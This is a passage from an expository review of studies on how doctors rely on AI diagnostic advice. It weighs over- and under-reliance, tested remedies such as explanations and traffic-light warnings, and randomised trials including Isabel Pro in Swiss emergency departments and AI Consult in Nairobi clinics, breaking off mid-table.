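The physicians' own treatment choices made it harder to see that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then recover, so the labels would appear correct. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare only the treated patients and notice that 70% recovered whatever their label. In the second experiment, physicians left an average of only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little chance to discover that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

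If diagnostic software reports that a patient with chest pain doesn't need a scan, and the doctor agrees, she will usually not find out whether the patient had a small clot. She therefore learns most about the software from the cases in which she ignores its advice.

It is unclear whether the physicians made this mistake because the labels came from a machine. Vinas and colleagues had no group that saw unlabelled patients or labels from another source. The team's earlier experiments found the same pattern among members of the public, who saw similar labels that were not explicitly described as the work of AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which identical false advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary trust in advice. In the first experiment, physicians'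 attitudes to AI, and how reliable they judged this system to be, did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them the system was experimental. This is a better excuse for their early decisions than for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

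### How much of the agreement the machine causes

A doctor and a machine can make the same mistake independently, just as two doctors who have never met may both mistake an embolism for a muscle strain because the case looks like a strain. To measure how often this happens, researchers can have the machine produce advice in every case but show it to the doctor in only some of them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* studied 13 family doctors in Madrid. They held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden. The researchers did not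 plant any errors, but the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%).

The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched what the assistant rated highly likely. The second row is calculated from the published counts.

| | Doctor saw the suggestion | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| Assistant right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

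When the assistant was wrong, doctors who had not seen its suggestion still made the same mistake in 40.4% of consultations. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches among doctors who saw the suggestion would have happened anyway, and showing it accounts for only about eight. Counting all 29 as over-reliance would exaggerate the effect more than threefold. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the sample is too small to be sure that showing the suggestion had any effect.

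Such a high rate of coincidence is less surprising because the assistant had only the conversation to go on. If a doctor never asked about the patient's legs, both she and the assistant lacked that information. The study also counted a match with any diagnosis the assistant had rated highly likely, which leaves more room for chance agreement than a single suggestion would.

Planted errors may coincide with doctors' own mistakes less often than a machine's real errors do. A researcher can attach false advice to a case that most doctors would get right, whereas a machine's real errors tend to occur in cases that are hard for doctors too. The same number of diagnoses matching the wrong advice can therefore reflect more deference when the errors were planted.

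In the second row of the table, seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points when the assistant was right and by about 17 points when it was wrong. There is therefore little sign that the doctors could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, although the numbers are too small to rule it out. They still benefited, because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. Doctors could give up to three final answers, and the share of consultations in which these included the right diagnosis rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment. The improvement in their first answers was smaller and not statistically significant.

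Pathologists showed a clearer gain in another test with a machine that made its own errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung tissue cases with and without a program called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the program and 91.7% with it, a net gain of about 450 correct diagnoses over 5,264 pairs of readings. Pathologists could show this gain even if they relied on the program far too heavily, as long as it was seldom wrong.

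The program also increased agreement among the pathologists, raising their kappa score from 0.55 to 0.76. Much of this increase is expected when more people get the right answer. But pathologists who rely on the same output can also agree on its mistakes, so a second pathologist who uses the same program is a weaker check than one who works without it.

### Experience, difficulty and time pressure

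Experience seems to protect clinicians from bad advice, though not completely. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a larger contrast. When their software wrongly classified a child, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 66.7% of the time, and trainees were never right. But the published percentages imply only about ten decisions with wrong advice, about four of them by trainees, and the mammography result is based on only five very experienced radiologists.

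A likely explanation is that experienced clinicians more often have a firm view of their own to weigh against the machine's. Inexperience leaves trainees more exposed to bad advice, but it also gives them more to gain from good advice. In the Madrid consultations, the quarter of doctors who did worst alone gained 34.8 points with the assistant, while the quarter who did best lost 3.0. Similarly, doctors gained 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lost 7.7 on the easiest.

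These last figures almost certainly overstate the contrast. The researchers defined a case as difficult if unassisted doctors had got it wrong, and on average only three unassisted doctors saw each case. Some cases will have been classed as difficult only because those few doctors happened to make mistakes. The next doctors to see such a case would probably do better with or without the assistant. Likewise, if all the unassisted doctors got a case right, the assisted ones could only do equally well or worse. The same problem affects the comparison between weak and strong doctors.

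In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians each judge 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. They reported less trust in the machine when they found a case hard, though one might expect clinicians to lean on it most then. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the right ones. Reported trust is therefore a poor guide to what clinicians do with a particular piece of advice.

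Even so, these participants could partly tell good recommendations from bad. They decided correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. This differs from the Madrid result, perhaps because errors invented for an experiment are easier to spot than errors a machine makes on a hard case.

In an emergency department, time pressure is probably the condition that matters most, but there is very little evidence on it. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of the limit. They also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. In Madrid, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had completed many consultations in the previous two hours, but this could easily have been chance. Using the assistant also made consultations about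 11% longer, which would be a problem for a doctor already short of time.

### Common errors in the laboratory and rare ones in practice

A standard objection to these experiments is that the machine is wrong far too often. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial had planted errors, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour's experiment had biased predictions. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography experiment far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings did not affect any patient.

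The objection is correct about total harm. Jabbour and colleagues found that standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If only one case in 50 had a biased prediction, the average gain across all cases would be about 2.8 points and the average loss about 0.2. An experiment with planted errors can show how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, but its overall result is little help in deciding whether a hospital should install the software.

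High error rates can also occur when researchers don't plant any errors. The assistant in Madrid was wrong in 38% of consultations because the cases were hard. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but doctors may consult them mainly about patients who puzzle them, and the error rate among those patients could be well above the average.

Defenders of the experiments can also reply that rare errors may be harder to catch. People who keep seeing mistakes have reason to become suspicious. In the nurses' experiment, trust fell by about half a point over the 21 cases, although only in one of the two series. A doctor whose software has been right for months has no such warning. None of these experiments varied the error rate to test whether clinicians miss rare errors more often, but simple arithmetic supports the reply.

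Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 380 | 240 (63%) |
| 98% | 212 | 16 (8%) |

When the clinician disagrees with the weaker machine, she should usually trust herself. If she overruled the better machine whenever they disagreed, she would be wrong 12 times out of 13. If she knows this and has nothing else to go on, she will defer every time and catch none of the machine's errors. Deferring is reasonable, since it makes her right 98% of the time instead of 80%. But a hospital that installs the better machine can't count on her to catch its errors in the other 2% of cases unless she has information the machine wasn't given, such as that the patient's calf is swollen.

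## Experiments in which good advice changes little, and tests of remedies

In some experiments, a machine does much better than the clinicians who consult it, yet consulting it hardly raises their scores. The clinicians may be rejecting good advice, which is called under-reliance. They may also be getting poor answers because they query the machine poorly, or the machine may have had little good advice to give. Overall scores look much the same whichever explanation is right, but only under-reliance is a problem of deference.

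### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

The best-known result of this kind dates from late 2023, when chatbots were new to many doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference material, and the other half had only the reference material. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

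The scoring rules may account for part of that gap. Of the 19 points available per case, only two were for the final diagnosis, while up to 12 were for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses. A language model writes such lists in seconds, whereas a physician with ten minutes per case may know why a clot is unlikely and not write it down. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). The trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement in diagnosis. The model's own score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

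Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as another explanation, since the physicians had not been trained to prompt the model. Physicians who used it at least monthly seemed to gain about 5 points from it, while the others seemed to gain nothing, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the groups.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, later tested software that does most of the prompting, using the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians. They gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions and told the physicians to paste in the whole case. The software then compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised both. Physicians scored 85% if they saw the model's answer first and 82% if they saw it after giving their own, compared with 75% for unaided answers.

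This supports the idea that the physicians in the earlier trial got too little out of the model. It doesn't show that prompting was the reason, because Everett and colleagues also added the comparison and criticism. Their participants were also more familiar with the technology. Only 9% had never used generative AI, while a fifth of the earlier GPT-4 group had never used ChatGPT. The 75% came from the first answers of physicians who later saw the model's opinion, so some of their improvement may be due to a second look at the case.

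Distrust is harder to assess. All 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived used the model, but Goh and colleagues did not measure how often its advice changed an answer. Physicians who trust the model can also reject its advice because they are too sure of their own judgment. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people underused AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they underrated the AI. Distrust and overconfidence would need different remedies, since proof that the model is accurate does little to sway a doctor who already trusts it but is certain that her patient has a muscle strain.

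Finally, physicians may anchor on a first impression and use the model only to confirm it. But in the later trial, the 43 physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the model's often improved theirs afterward. In 85 of their 146 cases, the initial answer earned fewer than the four points available for the final diagnosis and next steps, and the score rose in 52 of those 85. Fourteen of these physicians wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed an answer after reading its output. Anchoring may have been stronger in the 2023 trial, where the screen did not show the two opinions side by side.

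### A trial in which the advice was weak

The ALLIANCE trial, which Johannes Knitza and colleagues posted in August 2026, at first appears to repeat the GPT-4 result. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three rheumatology cases. They used either their usual resources or Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based program certified in Europe for medical use. One case was a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease.

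| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Right diagnosis in the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

The last column shows that the doctors were not ignoring good advice. The program was wrong two-thirds of the time, so physicians who copied its leading diagnosis every time would have scored 33.3%, the same as their actual score. Knitza's team reports substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, though only from exploratory analyses.

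The program still gave better answers than the physicians had before consulting it, when their accuracy was 22.2%, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Physicians in the comparison group, who used ordinary search, improved by about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, but took more than twice as long. The program's benefit was therefore speed, though the other physicians may have spent some of the extra time checking.

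Physicians were also more confident than their results justified. Their average confidence rose from 39% before they used the program to 57% afterwards, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Confidence exceeded accuracy in the comparison group too, so the program was not the only cause of the overconfidence.

Three cases are too few to judge LLMs in rheumatology. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial that Knitza also worked on, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found that a language model did help students.

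### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Clinicians sometimes reject good advice on a large scale. They did so with real patients in Kenya, where they often ignored sound warnings, and in an online experiment with 223 dermatologists in Germany. In that experiment, reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025), each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the rating of a supposed AI system and could change their own. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

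| | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Only the machine right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 569 | 487 |
| Neither right | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas copying the machine would have given them 79.2%. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the machine's was right, they switched to the machine's 10.0% of the time (relative AI reliance). When their first diagnosis was right and the machine's was wrong, they kept their own 85.6% of the time (relative self-reliance). In the CORA study, both rates were about 64%.

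The 10.0% figure somewhat understates how much the dermatologists followed the advice, because Küper counted a rating as right only if it was 40 or below for a benign lesion, or above 60 for a malignant one. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken much of the advice, but the answer still counted as wrong. The cutoffs could also exaggerate a small change, since a move from 35 to 45 on a benign lesion was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

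However, the weight of advice, a measure without these cut-offs, also shows little influence. It is the distance a person moves towards the machine's answer, divided by the distance between the person's first answer and the machine's. It averaged about 0.1, so a dermatologist who began at 30 and saw a machine rating of 80 would typically have moved to about 35. The weight was only very slightly higher for correct advice than for incorrect advice.

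More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the system a little less, which protected them from its mistakes but also kept them from using its corrections. Confidence in an initial answer did not change the relationship between trust and reliance. Participants learned which of the system's ratings were correct only at the end, so they could not discover during the experiment that the system was right in 71% of the disagreements where only one side was right.

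Most studies find a larger benefit than this. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better on average than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the machine working separately, and some did worse. This average lies between the one-point gain in the dermatology experiment and the 12-point gain with CORA. It combines different tasks and machines, so it is a poor predictor of any particular hospital's gain.

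### Telling better judgement from more trust

The German dermatologists who reported more trust in the system had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so they accepted more of both its good and its bad advice. A remedy can easily have the same effect on clinicians, and if the system is good, this alone raises accuracy.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with visual puzzles in which some participants saw a written explanation from an LLM with each prediction, and others saw the probability that the prediction was right.

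| | Written explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct predictions | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Answered correctly despite a wrong prediction | 16.2% | 37.5% |

These differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, the explanations made people trust the machine's advice more, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, people would be more accurate with explanations than with probabilities if the machine were right more than about 72% of the time, and less accurate if it were right less often. A trial with a very accurate machine could therefore make explanations look like a remedy for under-reliance, and a trial with many planted errors could make probabilities look like a remedy for over-reliance.

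A remedy improves judgement only if it raises one of the two reliance rates without lowering the other by much. Checking this requires separate results for right and wrong advice, which several of the most promising trials have not reported.

### Showing the machine's opinion first or second

Making doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the machine's should protect them from its mistakes, but might also make them less willing to accept its corrections. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse and found an overall difference of 3.0 points in favour of seeing the model first, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the difference was 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).

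The trial does not show whether either order reduced over-reliance, because it did not separate cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong. The model alone averaged 87%, so physicians would have scored higher just by adopting more of its answers. Everett and colleagues suspect that its answers are more persuasive when they come first. Seeing the model's answers first may well reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

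There is a little more evidence about physicians who saw the model's advice after answering on their own, because their earlier answers were recorded. Their score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so good advice seems to have corrected several times as many answers as bad advice made worse. But some of the changes in either direction may have come from the physicians reconsidering on their own.

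The model's answers also shifted towards the physician's when it received them first. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of the cases in which the physician had gone first, and in 3% of the others, although the model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. Such agreement does not independently support the physician's diagnosis. Software could prevent the problem by generating the model's list before giving the model the physician's.

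Physicians in the trial caught some mistakes during their conversations with the model. One noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. The model accepted the correction in its next reply.

### Reasons, lists and bare answers

A second possible remedy is to show doctors the machine's reasons so that they can check them. Philipp Spitzer and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

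| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's leading diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot the model's errors.

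The last two rows give only limited support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed both wrong and right diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They did follow more of the right diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation (94.0% compared with 81.2%), which helped their scores but hardly suggests that they were checking the reasons carefully. On these figures, step-by-step reasoning did not reduce over-reliance compared with a bare answer, and at most it slightly reduced under-reliance.

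The list of five did much worse. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and many masses in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 named this in its step-by-step answer, but its list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma. A list is supposed to keep a doctor's mind open, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a reader stops thinking about what it leaves out.

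However, the formats differed in accuracy as well as presentation. The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, while its leading diagnosis was right in 13 when it gave a list. If, hypothetically, radiologists were right 90% of the time after correct advice and 30% after incorrect advice, those three extra cases alone would raise their accuracy by nine percentage points, close to the actual gap of 9.7 points between the two groups.

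Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the reasoning group still did best. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning group no longer did best, with an accuracy of 94.0% against 95.8% for the list. This second comparison is fairer, but it uses fewer cases and leaves out those in which the advice differed most.

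The 80.0% may also exaggerate how much the list misled people, because it includes any mistakes that the radiologists would have made without it.

Results outside medicine are less encouraging for explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more often when its prediction came with an explanation, but much of the increase was on trials where the prediction was wrong, and their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A fluent explanation can be equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong, so a doctor needs enough knowledge to test the reasons she reads.

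### A traffic light from three other models

Software can display a warning when its advice looks doubtful, instead of giving reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested such warnings with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. Such training had not prevented errors in the team's earlier trial. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

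Half of the physicians also received a two-part nudge. One part stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic initial expectations. The other showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average of three LLMs from different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

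This is one of the better results for any remedy, but the published summary does not report it separately for right and wrong advice. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with good advice, it raised scores by about 15 points on the three with bad advice. It could also have raised scores by 20 points after bad advice and lowered them by five after good advice. In that case, the nudge would have reduced over-reliance by making physicians more suspicious of all advice, and it might do more harm than good in a clinic where the advice was nearly always right. Because half of the recommendations were wrong, the improvement makes it likely that over-reliance fell, but the effect on under-reliance is unknown.

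The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. Three other models can probably detect a serious mistake that a researcher inserted into an otherwise good answer, but they are less likely to detect one that they would make themselves. A traffic light based on similar models might well have been green for the cases that every AI system missed in the Polish comparison.

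If the ratings are good, physicians may not need to act on them, because a hospital could let the software withhold or redo any answer that the other models rated poorly. Agarwal and Moehring go further in their work on fact-checking, where they found it best to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Once this was done, showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. It is unknown whether the same would be true in diagnosis, since a doctor can examine the patient, while a fact-checker mostly reads text the AI has already processed.

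### The machine's record on similar cases

A doctor can learn little about the patient in front of her from the software's overall accuracy. The software could instead report how often it has been right about similar patients, for example that it was right in 60% of earlier cases with sharp chest pain and a fast pulse. If that is lower than its overall accuracy, the doctor would know to be more careful with this patient.

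*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 272 members of the US public, who had to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from an AI model with 80% accuracy. To find where the model tended to be wrong, the researchers trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to predict from a person's details whether the main model would be right. The tree sorted the people being judged into groups, and the researchers counted how often the main model had been right for each group.

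Participants worked without AI or saw an AI's prediction in one of four forms: alone, after a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, with the AI's confidence in that prediction, or with its accuracy for similar people. They made ten practice judgements, then 40 more for a bonus. The prediction was wrong in eight of the 40. The displayed confidence or accuracy was appropriately low in four of these and misleadingly high in the other four.

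*Beyond Predictions* reports that people were better at judging when to trust the model if they saw either its confidence or its record on similar cases, with a slight advantage for the record. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same team, returns to that experiment and applies the results to medicine. It reports that the record on similar cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, and that stating the overall accuracy did not help. The earlier paper had concluded that any information about performance was better than none, so it is unsettled whether stating overall accuracy helps. If the later analysis is right, the traffic light probably helped the physicians in the nudge trial more than the benchmark figure did.

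Of all these remedies, this one has the most direct evidence that it improves judgement instead of shifting trust up or down. It seems to have reduced over-reliance, since it helped when the AI was wrong, but its effect on under-reliance is less clear. The benefit when the AI was confidently wrong is odd, because the researchers chose cases in which the AI's confidence and its record on similar people were either both above 80% or both below it. In those confident errors the record was also misleadingly high, so it could have helped only by being less extreme than the confidence or by making people think differently about the case.

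The participants were not judging patients, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. Doctors rarely get feedback that quickly. The decision tree was also a weak guide, with an accuracy of 66% when guessing would give about 50%.

To display such a record, a hospital would have to establish the final diagnosis for many earlier patients and decide which of them counted as similar. The accuracy figure is imprecise when there are few similar patients. If the software was right in 18 of 20 earlier cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The record will be shortest for unusual cases, in which doctors most need to know whether to trust the software.

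## Randomised trials with real patients

Experiments with written cases end with the clinician's answer. A better diagnosis helps a real patient only if it changes the treatment and the treatment changes the course of the illness. A randomised trial can test this whole sequence by giving the software to some clinicians but not others and following up both groups' patients. Two large trials, one in Switzerland and one in Kenya, have tested programs that cover a wide range of illnesses, and neither found a clear benefit for patients.

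Both trials were cluster-randomised, meaning they randomly assigned whole groups, such as all of one clinician's patients, to each arm. If a trial assigned patients individually, a clinician could learn something from the software with one patient and then use it on another in the comparison group.

### Isabel Pro in four emergency departments

Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between usual care and Isabel Pro, a program that matches typed findings to a disease database. Hautz and colleagues randomly assigned each department to one of two schedules. They analysed 1,204 adults, 559 of whom came during periods with the program. All had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Chest pain was not a qualifying symptom because doctors already have well-defined procedures for it, and the researchers wanted patients whom a list of possible diagnoses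 was most likely to help.

Nurses reminded the junior doctors to use the program, and there were only 40 patients for whom the doctor never did.

The researchers could not simply count wrong diagnoses, so they looked for the four events in the table, which were signs that something might have gone wrong. A patient who had any of these events counted as having a poor result.

| | With Isabel Pro | Usual care |
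|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled medical care within 14 days | 67 (12%) | 68 (11%) |
| Different diagnosis at follow-up | 41 (7%) | 60 (9%) |
| Death within 14 days | 2 | 3 |
| Unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours | 0 | 1 |
| Any of these | 100 of 559 (18%) | 119 of 645 (18%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for a poor result was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). The odds are the number of patients with a poor result divided by the number without one, and a ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with the program.

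To check this composite measure, two emergency consultants read the full records of 50 patients with a poor result and 50 without. They found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. Patients flagged by the measure were at much higher risk, but nearly half of them had no missed diagnosis, because people go back to a doctor for many other reasons.

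These false alarms make a real benefit harder to detect. If Isabel Pro had prevented a third of the missed diagnoses among patients with a poor result, and those patients had then done well, the share with a poor result would have fallen from about 18% to 15%. The odds ratio would have been about 0.79, which is inside the confidence interval. If it had prevented half, the odds ratio would have been about 0.69, just outside the interval. The trial is evidence against a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still be useful.

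The most relevant of the four events is a change of diagnosis, which was somewhat less common with the program (adjusted odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.47 to 1.13). The difference was larger among women (7% with the program, 13% without), while men showed no benefit. Hautz and colleagues did not expect this and treat it as an idea for further research. But more patients sought unscheduled care within seven days when their doctor had used the program (10% compared with 7%). With so many comparisons, chance could easily have produced either this result or the one among women.

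There is little sign that Isabel Pro broadened doctors' differentials, as it is meant to. Doctors recorded only a main diagnosis for 79% of patients when they had the program and 78% when they did not. Those with the program may have considered more possibilities and rejected them before the patient left. They did not order noticeably more CT scans, so the program's long lists don't seem to have led them to search for rare diseases. Junior doctors in both groups discussed every patient with a senior colleague, which probably left fewer mistakes for the program to correct.

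Hautz and colleagues left the question of how often the program's list contained the final diagnosis to a separate publication. The main result therefore doesn't show whether the doctors ignored good suggestions or rarely received any.

### Traffic-light warnings in Nairobi

The Kenyan research shows much more clearly how clinicians responded to advice. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's warning software, AI Consult. Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds.

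- **Green** means no concerns, and the officer sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious concern. A message covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda arrived at this design after several that worked less well. The first version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. The designers then considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By that point the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable changing them. Experiments with written cases can't detect this reason for rejecting good advice, because they involve no patients.

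In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group they came from. In the main study period, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures, roughly 29% of visits with AI Consult had diagnostic errors, compared with 35% of visits without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

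The benefit was much smaller at first. AI Consult also ran for the comparison group with its warnings hidden, so the researchers could compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits did in both groups, which means that seeing the warnings made little difference to what officers did. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable and began to coach the officers. Colleagues presented cases in which a warning had helped, and each officer received a score and a ranking against the others. Unresolved red warnings fell to 20% of visits in the group that could see them and stayed at about 40% in the group that couldn't.

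In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6% and not statistically significant. According to Penda's own review, the model's advice was good from early on, so much of the later gain probably came from getting officers to see and act on the warnings.

The colours were informative, but a green tick did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. The physicians were themselves inconsistent, however. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was not far above chance (kappa 0.23).

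Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### More failures in the raw count, fewer after adjustment

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They ran the trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, randomly assigning 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to provide usual care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants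 phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Among the 9,347 patients analysed, 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) had a treatment failure with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) had one without it. The crude odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly in favour of usual care. After adjusting for which clinic each patient attended and which officer they saw, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI Consult.

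The paper doesn't explain this reversal, but its table of patients by clinic suggests a likely reason. Random assignment of officers to the two groups left the patients at individual clinics very unevenly divided. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the software, the AI Consult group would have had more of them even if the software helped.

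An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
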